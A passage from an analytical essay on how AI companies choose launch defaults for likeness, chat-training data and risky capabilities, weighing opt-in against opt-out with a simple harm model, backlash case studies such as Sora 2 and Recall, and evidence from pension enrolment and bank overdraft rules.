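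Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, traced 43 disputes in detail and concluded that coalitions help but are not enough. Four of the disputes ended within a year, including the one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In each of the four, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. Staff protests at Google ended one military contract, Project Maven, but a later protest over an Israeli government contract failed because the contract's terms prevented Google from withdrawing. That fits the calculation above, in which the difficulty of retreating matters as much as the amount of anger. The study offers little evidence about scattered users, though, because it left out online complaints that made no specific demand.

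### What companies learn only by releasing

Companies have a serious defence for launching before everyone agrees. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of systems and using each to make the next safer. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's reasons, which include learning about misuse and giving society time to adapt.

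Some problems do appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and restored access to a limited group. Facebook's News Feed is a different argument for pressing on, because members who had protested against it came to like it. A company that always gave way, or always asked first, would lose some products that people turn out to want.

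Neither example shows that a company needs a wide default to learn. OpenAI found its model's failures during limited internal use. With Sora, it learned something similar from the one group that had opted in. Altman had expected people to make their cameos either public or private, and was surprised that many wanted public cameos that didn't say offensive things, according to Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming?*. Anthropic also learned from use, but it started cautiously, launching Fable with strict biology filters and loosening them two months later.

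Testing with a small or willing group can still be misleading. People who volunteer their own faces are not the people most likely to object, and a company's staff are unlikely to make cruel videos of dead celebrities. A wide release reveals more about harms that depend on large numbers of strangers, but people are harmed in the process.

### Which objections were foreseeable

Most of the objections in the table concerned things the company knew or could easily have found out. *Forgiveness Before Permission* points out that OpenAI's own safety document listed misuse of people's likenesses as a risk. On launch day, the law professor Mark Lemley warned that the opt-out for characters would invite lawsuits and mentioned Anthropic's settlement of at least $1.5 billion with authors, according to The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025). The Decoder's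 *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists* doubts that OpenAI was caught off guard, since it had already faced the dispute over Studio Ghibli-style pictures.

Meta had even less excuse, because it launched tagging nine months after Hollywood's fight over Sora. A routine security review should have found Recall's unencrypted database. HubSpot could have asked a few customers how they felt about competitors getting their contacts, and xAI could have looked at the filters on rival image tools.

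Other reactions were harder to predict. OpenAI knew how many people used GPT-4o but couldn't tell from usage figures that some of them would grieve for it. Similarly, few managers would expect the backlash Mozilla faced over features that stay off until someone agrees to use them. These harder cases mostly concerned how users felt about a product, while the easier ones mostly concerned people's control over their faces, work or data, where earlier disputes had shown how people would react.

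### Legal threats, competition and publicity

Public anger may get credit for changes that had other causes. Legal threats are the strongest other explanation for the changes to Grok and to Sora's characters. X's limits on Grok partly tracked the law, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* notes that the studios had recently sued other AI companies before the Sora change. But no obvious legal threat explains why OpenAI restored GPT-4o, Mozilla promised a kill switch or Anthropic revealed its hidden safeguard. Anthropic also kept its training switch preset to on after critics raised European privacy law. Legal risk can speed up a retreat, but companies sometimes retreat without it or hold their position despite it.

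Competition explains the launches better than the retreats. OpenAI defended Sora's opt-out by pointing to its rivals, GitHub cited industry practice, and Public Citizen accused OpenAI of rushing Sora out to beat competitors. Rivals can also make a retreat urgent. When ChatGPT users deleted the app over the Pentagon agreement, they could easily switch to Claude.

Seeking publicity is a plausible motive only for Sora. Google announced its training on search history in an email that was easy to miss, which suggests it wasn't seeking attention. Even for Sora, any publicity gain was brief. The app reached about one million users and then fell to around 500,000, according to The Decoder. Copyright disputes and worries about OpenAI's brand contributed to its closure, but The Decoder attributes it mainly to competition from Anthropic, so it shouldn't count as a victory for the protesters.

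### The disputes that never make the news

In the table, 80% of disputes ended with some change. That figure is a poor guide to how often backlash changes a policy, because a reversal makes a better story than a complaint that changes nothing. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a better sense of the usual outcome. The study used a language model to classify what happened after 1,060 AI incidents, and the model agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions checked. Those responsible made a public statement in 51% of incidents. Companies or others changed the AI's design in about 11% and discontinued a product or feature in about 4%.

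Those incidents include car crashes and wrongful arrests as well as unpopular defaults, and public outcry appeared in only 9% of them, so the figures don't measure how often outcry succeeds. They also come mostly from news reports, so less publicized failures are missing. EFF writes in the introduction to its October 2026 guide to opting out that every software update seems to bring new AI features. Few of those features will become the subject of a named dispute.

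The table also leaves out successes. A company that asks users first gets little coverage, and one that drops a bad default after an internal argument gets none. If many launches go this way, the table makes companies appear to misjudge people more often than they do.

To measure how often public anger changes a policy, researchers would need to choose the cases before knowing the outcomes. They could take every change to AI companies' terms that the independent trackers recorded in one year, including those the public didn't notice. They could then note which changes drew complaints and from whom, and check each default again twelve months later.

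## How labs could choose launch defaults for likeness, data and risky capabilities

A company can test a launch default before any backlash by estimating how many people would agree to it if asked, and how much harm would result from a default that is too permissive or too restrictive.

### A rule for choosing

An opt-out default includes some people who would have refused, while an opt-in default leaves out some who would have agreed. The better default is the one whose mistakes do less harm in total.

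Let s be the share of people who would agree to a clear question, h the harm to an unwilling person whom the company includes, and b the benefit that a willing person loses by staying out. Some of the people in the wrong place change the setting, and f is the share who do. It has one value under opt-out, where the unwilling have to act, and another under opt-in, where the willing do. Opt-in is better when:

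(1 − s) × (1 − f under opt-out) × h > s × (1 − f under opt-in) × b

Suppose 600 of 1,000 people would agree, so s is 0.6. Suppose also that 5% of the unwilling opt out under an opt-out default, and 20% of the willing opt in under an opt-in default. The second figure is higher because companies advertise features they want people to use and seldom advertise how to leave them. Under the opt-out default, 380 people stay in against their wishes. Under the opt-in default, 480 people miss something they would have liked. Opt-in is better if 380h is more than 480b, so h must be above about 1.26b.

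If 900 of the 1,000 people would agree, an opt-out default includes only 95 people against their wishes, while an opt-in default leaves out 720 who would have agreed. Opt-in is then better only if h is above about 7.6b. That can happen even for a popular feature, because h is an average and a few people may be harmed far more than the rest. Suppose inclusion usually harms an unwilling person by about b, but harms one in 1,000 of them 10,000 times as much, perhaps because a fake endorsement loses them their job. The average is then about 11b, so opt-in is better.

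Published figures make f hard to estimate. About 1% of Firefox users turned off all its AI features, but f is the share of *unwilling* users who did so. If 5% of users objected, f was 20%, and if half objected, it was 2%. If f is the same on both sides, it cancels out, and opt-in is better whenever h is above s / (1 − s) times b. That threshold is 1.5b when 60% of users would agree and 9b when 90% would.

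A company can measure s before launch by asking a few thousand randomly chosen users the real question, with two equally prominent buttons and a choice that takes effect. A survey is less reliable because people answered the hypothetical question about organ donation very differently from the real one. The company should also leave revenue from unwilling people out of b. Otherwise, the more it earned by including people against their wishes, the stronger the case for including them would look.

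### Requiring an answer

The rule above leaves out the effort of deciding, which is central to Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's theory of defaults. That effort matters most under an active choice, which avoids both kinds of mistake by requiring everyone to answer.

Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied the employer whose required yes-or-no question raised early pension enrolment by 28 percentage points over opt-in. Until November 1997 the employer, a large financial company, gave new staff 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the plan. The form came with legally required tax papers, and the personnel department reminded anyone who forgot. Only 5% never returned it, and the company treated them as having said no, without any penalty. The company then moved enrolment to a telephone line, which ended the required answer as a side effect,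 not as a planned experiment.

The study compared people hired from January to July 1997 with people hired in the same months of 1998. The two groups had similar ages and pay. Other changes that came with the telephone line made the plan more attractive, so the true effect of requiring an answer may have been larger than 28 points. But the study can't separate that effect from the effect of using a paper form.

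In Carroll and colleagues' model, requiring people to choose is best when they want very different things and tend to put decisions off. A default is better when most people want the same thing, or when they know much less about their own interests than a well-meaning planner does. People differ in whether they want chatbots trained on their conversations, and they procrastinate, which favours asking them. But few know what training would mean for them, which favours a default. However, the better-informed party here is the company, which wants the data, so it is a poor substitute for a well-meaning planner. It should ask users, explain the choice briefly, and exclude the conversations of anyone who doesn't answer.

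If answering imposes a burden of c on each person, and people answer accurately, the total burden of asking in the first example above is 1,000c, compared with 380h for the opt-out and 480b for the opt-in. Asking is therefore best when c is below both 0.38h and 0.48b. A ten-second question about years of private conversations should easily meet this test. A question about a new toolbar button probably won't, and the company can leave the button switched off without asking anyone.

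### Defaults that the company dislikes

An opt-in also changes who has to explain. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes set a default that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to reveal what it knows to get a different arrangement. They called this a penalty default. FindLaw's entry on default rules distinguishes penalty defaults from defaults that lawmakers expect people to keep.

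An opt-in default gives an AI company a reason to tell users about training on their data, because it must persuade them to agree. With an opt-out, the company does best if users never learn about the training. A liability rule for couriers could encourage disclosure in the same way. If couriers had to pay only for ordinary losses unless the sender had warned that a parcel was urgent, a factory waiting for a vital machine part would want to say so, and the courier could then charge more and take more care.

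*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how American banks defeated an opt-in rule on overdraft fees. When a customer's account is empty, the bank may pay for a card purchase anyway and charge a fee. Since July 2010, banks have generally needed the customer's agreement before charging these fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card purchases (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2014).

Most customers kept the default. PaymentsJournal's *CFPB Releases Overdraft Study* (2013) reports average opt-in rates for 2011 of 16.5% for existing accounts and 22.3% for new ones. But people who overdrew often, whom regulators most wanted to protect, were much more likely to opt in. At a group of large banks in late 2010, 45% of customers with more than ten overdrafts in half a year had opted in, compared with 15% of all account holders. At the banks that got the most customers to opt in, 66% of these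 heavy users had done so.

The banks concentrated on these customers because they paid most of the fees. According to Willis, banks telephoned them, approached them in branches and stationed staff beside cash machines. Online customers had to accept or refuse before they could see their accounts, and some who refused were asked again. In one survey, almost half of those who had opted in said they did so partly to stop the marketing. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, though no such fee existed. The banks replaced the default with an active choice for new customers, who had to tick a box either way. New customers agreed more often than existing ones.

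PYMNTS's *CFPB Weighs In (Again) On Overdraft-Protection Policies* reports that accounts with overdraft cover paid almost $260 a year in overdraft and related fees, while other accounts paid just over $35. Agreeing to the cover didn't cause all of that gap, since people who often run short of money have more reason to want it. According to CFPB's *Data Point* (2017), about 8% of accounts paid almost 75% of all overdraft fees.

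Some of these customers may have wanted the service. PYMNTS's *CFPB Overdraft Fee Report Slams ‘Surprises,’ but Data Shows Usefulness* reports that in households charged more than ten fees a year, over half of respondents had expected their latest overdraft. But people can expect a fee and still dislike it. Willis cites a 2012 survey in which more than three-quarters of people who had overdrawn would rather have had their card declined than pay a $35 fee.

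Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail when a company has a strong motive to oppose it and direct access to customers, the choice is confusing, and customers' preferences are uncertain. All four conditions apply to a chatbot company that wants training data. It can ask users every day to opt in, and few of them have firm views about model training.

Willis considers rules on how companies may ask people to leave a default, such as a ban on worse terms for those who keep it, but doubts they would be enough without direct limits on what companies may do. A lab that voluntarily chooses an opt-in could still avoid the banks' methods by asking at most once a year, giving both answers equal prominence and keeping every unrelated feature available to people who refuse. Google, by contrast, made people give up their search history to keep their data out of training.

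### Likeness

A feature that lets people make pictures of someone else should be opt-in at launch, with consent coming from the person pictured. A willing person who is left out misses some jokes with friends and can opt in within a minute, so b is small. An unwilling person may face a scam or a false endorsement, and nobody can recall a picture that strangers have copied. Meta could have surveyed account holders before launching its tagging feature, but even if 90% had said yes, those rare serious harms would probably have justified an opt-in.

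Once someone has agreed to the use of their likeness, a second default determines who may use it and for what. The safest default is to allow only that person to use it and let them widen access if they want. Sora's users got more control within a week of the launch. According to Sherwood News, they could set conditions on how they appeared in other people's videos, and an OpenAI employee's example required a hat reading "#1 Ketchup Fan" and banned mustard.

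Photographs that users upload are harder to handle, because the company has no account through which to ask the person shown. It could limit what the tool does with faces it hasn't verified. Restoring a scratched family photograph changes little about what the picture records, but putting the same people in a new scene creates a false record. A company could allow restoration for any photograph and require the subject's agreement for new scenes. This rule would block some harmless uses, such as birthday cards, and it would sometimes be unclear whether an edit repairs a photograph or invents something new.

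Using a character or a dead person's likeness should also require permission from someone other than the user. Studios can give permission for characters, and heirs can give it for people who died recently, provided the requirement ends after a fixed period. A general chatbot should refuse to make sexual images of identifiable people, even with permission.

### Training data

Training on chats is hard to reverse, so someone who refuses after the model has learned from their conversations gains little. The value of f under opt-out should therefore count only people who refuse before training begins. Someone who agrees late loses much less, because the company can use their chats in the next model. Suppose that 20% of unwilling people eventually opt out but only 5% do so before training, while the share of willing people who opt in rises from 20% to 50% over a few years. With s at 0.6, opt-in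 is then better once h is above about 0.8b, down from 1.26b when only 20% had opted in.

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people can't meaningfully withdraw consent to the use of their data unless the company retrains the model, and that some influence may remain even then. They call this the temporality problem. They also describe a scope problem, which is that people can't foresee what a model will do with what it learned. For example, a voice actor who agrees to record audiobooks may not have agreed to a synthetic voice that gives financial advice. A company that gets an opt-in should therefore ask again before using old data for a new purpose.

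The best argument for an opt-out here is that training data are a shared good. A better model helps everyone who uses it, including people who refused to share their data, and one person's chats make almost no difference to it. People who are willing to share therefore have little reason to look for the setting, and b should include what everyone else loses when they don't opt in. In the first example, the company would get data from 12% of users with an opt-in and 98% with an opt-out.

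The company would have about eight times as much data under the opt-out, but the model would not be eight times better. With an opt-in, a service with 100 million users would still have 12 million volunteers. GitHub's experiment with Microsoft employees suggests that data from even a limited group can improve a product. If a lab believes the additional 86% of users under an opt-out make a large difference, it could train two smaller models, one on each amount of data, and publish the results. Asking every user to choose would also close much of the gap, because it would reach willing people who never open the settings.

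For consumer chats, the best design is to ask people whether their chats can be used for training, with neither answer preselected, and to train on them only if they say yes. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up would have been close to this if its switch had not been preset to allow training.

If 99% of users would agree to share some data, such as crash reports with no personal content, an opt-out with a visible notice is better than an opt-in unless the harm to the remaining 1% is very large. Neither default suits data about people other than the user, such as the contacts in a sales database. A company should leave their details out of shared products or ask them directly.

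### Risky capabilities

A hacking model mostly harms people who have no account and so no setting to change, which means their f is zero under any default. The company has to compare open release with gated access on their behalf.

Vetting users can be better than either releasing a model openly or withholding it, depending on how much damage an attacker would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 100,000 potential users of an unrestricted model would attack someone with it, and that each honest user would gain $100. Vetting admits 60% of the honest users and 10% of the attackers. For every 100,000 potential users, honest users lose $4 million in benefits and vetting stops 0.9 attackers on average, so vetting is better than open release if an attacker would do more than about $4.4 million of damage. The admitted users still gain $6 million, and 0.1 attackers get through on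 average, so vetting is better than withholding the model if the damage is below $60 million.

An engineered disease could do far more damage than that, which is a reason for a model to refuse the most dangerous biology requests from almost everyone unless vetting is nearly perfect. Ordinary security work, such as patching a known flaw, is low-risk, and a public model can help anyone with it.

Security fixes protect people who never use the model, so the benefit per honest user may be much more than $100. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, the gate prevents only the extra damage that this model would make possible. The estimate of how many users are attackers is little better than a guess, which is a reason to start with strict limits and loosen them as evidence comes in. Users should be able to see the limits, as Anthropic learned from its hidden safeguard.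 Outsiders should check the estimates, because a company that wants to sell the model has a reason to underestimate the risk.

### Would an opt-in launch have helped?

The table gives a judgement on each of the main disputes, assuming the company had launched with an opt-in and otherwise built the same product.

| Case | Would an opt-in have prevented the harm? | Would it have prevented the anger? | What else the company needed |
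|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon | Mostly | Mostly | A stop to data from partner sites |
| Sora 2, characters | Mostly | Mostly | Filters that worked |
| Sora 2, living people | It was already opt-in | It was already opt-in | Better detection of real faces and voices |
| Sora 2, dead public figures | Mostly, if heirs gave permission | Mostly | A time limit on heirs' control |
| Muse Image | Mostly | Yes | Limits on uploaded photos |
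| Grok's image editing | No, if only users opted in | No | Refusal of sexual images of real people |
| HubSpot | For customers, but not their contacts | Mostly | Protection for the contacts |
| Google search history | Yes | Mostly | Separate settings for history and training |
| Claude chats | Yes | Mostly | Shorter storage |
| GitHub Copilot | Mostly | Mostly | Agreement from whoever owned the code |
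| Recall | Partly | Partly | Encryption |
| Firefox | AI features already waited for agreement | No | A clearer announcement |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard | No | No | Notice to users |
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | No | No | Limits on surveillance before signing |
| Removal of GPT-4o | No | Yes, if users could have chosen to keep it | Earlier notice and clear warnings |

An opt-in would probably have prevented most of the harm and anger in eight of the fifteen disputes, all about likenesses, creative work or data. The case is strongest for Muse Image, because the talent agency and the actors' union asked for this rule and Meta later built a version of it. The benefit is less certain for Sora's characters, because studios might still have objected that OpenAI had trained its model on their films, and some characters would have got through the filters.

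The right default for Claude chats and GitHub Copilot is less clear than the table suggests. Few people protested, and nobody has shown that a particular user was harmed, so an opt-in would have prevented fairly little anger and lost the companies most of the data. The case for opt-in depends on how much weight one gives to people who would have refused but never noticed the switch.

In the other cases, opt-in failed or did not address the problem. Sora's opt-in policy did not keep Bryan Cranston out of its videos, so a company should test how often its filters miss someone and publish the results. Making Recall opt-in did not by itself encrypt its database. In the Pentagon dispute, there was no way to ask the people whom the government might watch for their consent.

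### The costs of asking

Consent fatigue, familiar from cookie banners, is a serious objection to active choice. It is a weaker objection to opt-in, because a feature can stay off without a pop-up. People get repeated requests when companies want a yes and are allowed to keep asking. A lab could limit itself to one question a year across all its products, and ask only about choices that are hard to undo.

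A single signal that every company had to obey would save more effort, but it would need enforcement. *Who sets the consent signal?* notes that earlier signals, including the browser setting Do Not Track, depended on whether the companies receiving them accepted them as the user's own choice.

The objection about rivals is harder to answer. A lab that asks first may get less data and fewer viral pictures than one that doesn't, and its restraint won't protect people from the rival. The loss is smaller for likenesses, because Sora's cameos were popular without including anyone by default. It is larger for data, where most of the main chatbot companies use an opt-out. Apple's tracking rule avoided this problem by applying to every app, though it didn't apply to Apple's own advertising in the same way. Law can do the same for a whole market. Without such a law, a lab can reasonably weigh what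 it would lose by asking first, but its rivals' practices don't reduce the harm to its own users, so h stays the same.

Volunteers also differ from other users, and a model that learned only from them might serve others worse. Chatbot enthusiasts may agree to share their data more readily than people who ask about their health or their debts. *Who sets the consent signal?* warns that platform defaults affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian material is available for training. A lab can reduce the skew by paying a representative panel or giving more weight to groups that rarely volunteer. Opt-out data has gaps too, because privacy-minded people leave, but those gaps are smaller. The skew is therefore a real drawback of opt-in, and companies could measure it.

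The last objection is that people may have to give a company a scan of their face to control how their likeness is used. *Sam Altman says Sora will add ‘granular,’ opt-in copyright controls* (Ha, 2025) describes cameos as a feature for which users upload biometric data. Someone who distrusts OpenAI might not want to give it a face scan just to stay out of videos.

With an opt-in, the company needs face scans only from people who want to appear, and can block any uploaded face that doesn't match one of those scans. Matching still means analysing the faces of people who never agreed, so the company should delete the results immediately. Famous people are harder to protect because a model may produce their faces from a written description, but the company could check generated faces against published photographs. An opt-out is worse for privacy, since a person who wants to refuse may have to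 supply a picture so that the company knows whom to exclude.

### Finer-grained consent

A single yes-or-no choice for all uses poorly suits people who would allow some and refuse others. Several proposals would let them make more specific choices.

| Proposal | What people can specify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may visit which parts of a site | Has no setting for AI training as such |
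| Content Signals, from Cloudflare | Separate answers for training and for AI outputs | Applies to a whole site |
| AI Preferences, a draft internet standard | Training, outputs and search, down to single items | Depends on developers obeying it |
| TDMRep, a web protocol for data mining | Custom terms for a site, page or file | Few sites use it |
| Consent checks during generation (Hutiri and colleagues) | Who may use a work or likeness, and for what | Needs the AI company to run the checks |
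| Sora's cameo preferences | Contexts, clothing and other conditions | Covers one app |

The most ambitious of these comes from Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*. They propose asking for consent when a company trains a model, when a user asks it for something, and when someone distributes the result. They focus on the second point, where a software agent would compare each request with the rightsholder's conditions and leave out anyone who had set none. A singer could, for example, allow fan remixes but forbid advertisements.

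Hutiri and colleagues point out that opting out of training has no effect once a model has learned from a work, and that developers can then train later models on the first one's output, where nobody can trace the original. Checking each request would still work in both cases. It would also cover artistic style, which copyright usually doesn't protect. The researchers work for Sony AI, part of a group with large music and film businesses, and rightsholders like Sony would gain from such a system.

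The proposal also has practical weaknesses. A song can have several singers, a writer and a producer, who may set conflicting conditions. Users can lie about what a video is for, and people who run models on their own computers can remove the checks. For a large service with identified accounts, though, the proposal would still be clearly better than blocking every request that mentions a protected name, because it would allow the uses that owners want.

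Evidence from European websites suggests that detailed options spread only when someone other than the site's owner sets them. TDMRep has the most detailed terms of the web signals in the table, but it was the main mechanism for at most 1.73% of refusals in the five countries that *Who sets the consent signal?* covers. Content Signals spread further because the shop platform Shoptet preset them. Shopkeepers can choose separately for search, AI answers and AI training, and Shoptet's default allows search, refuses training and leaves AI answers unset.

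A platform could also ask each new customer for permission during setup and treat a skipped question as a refusal. It can probably ask about only three or four uses at that point, since a customer who has to answer thirty questions will accept whatever is on the screen.
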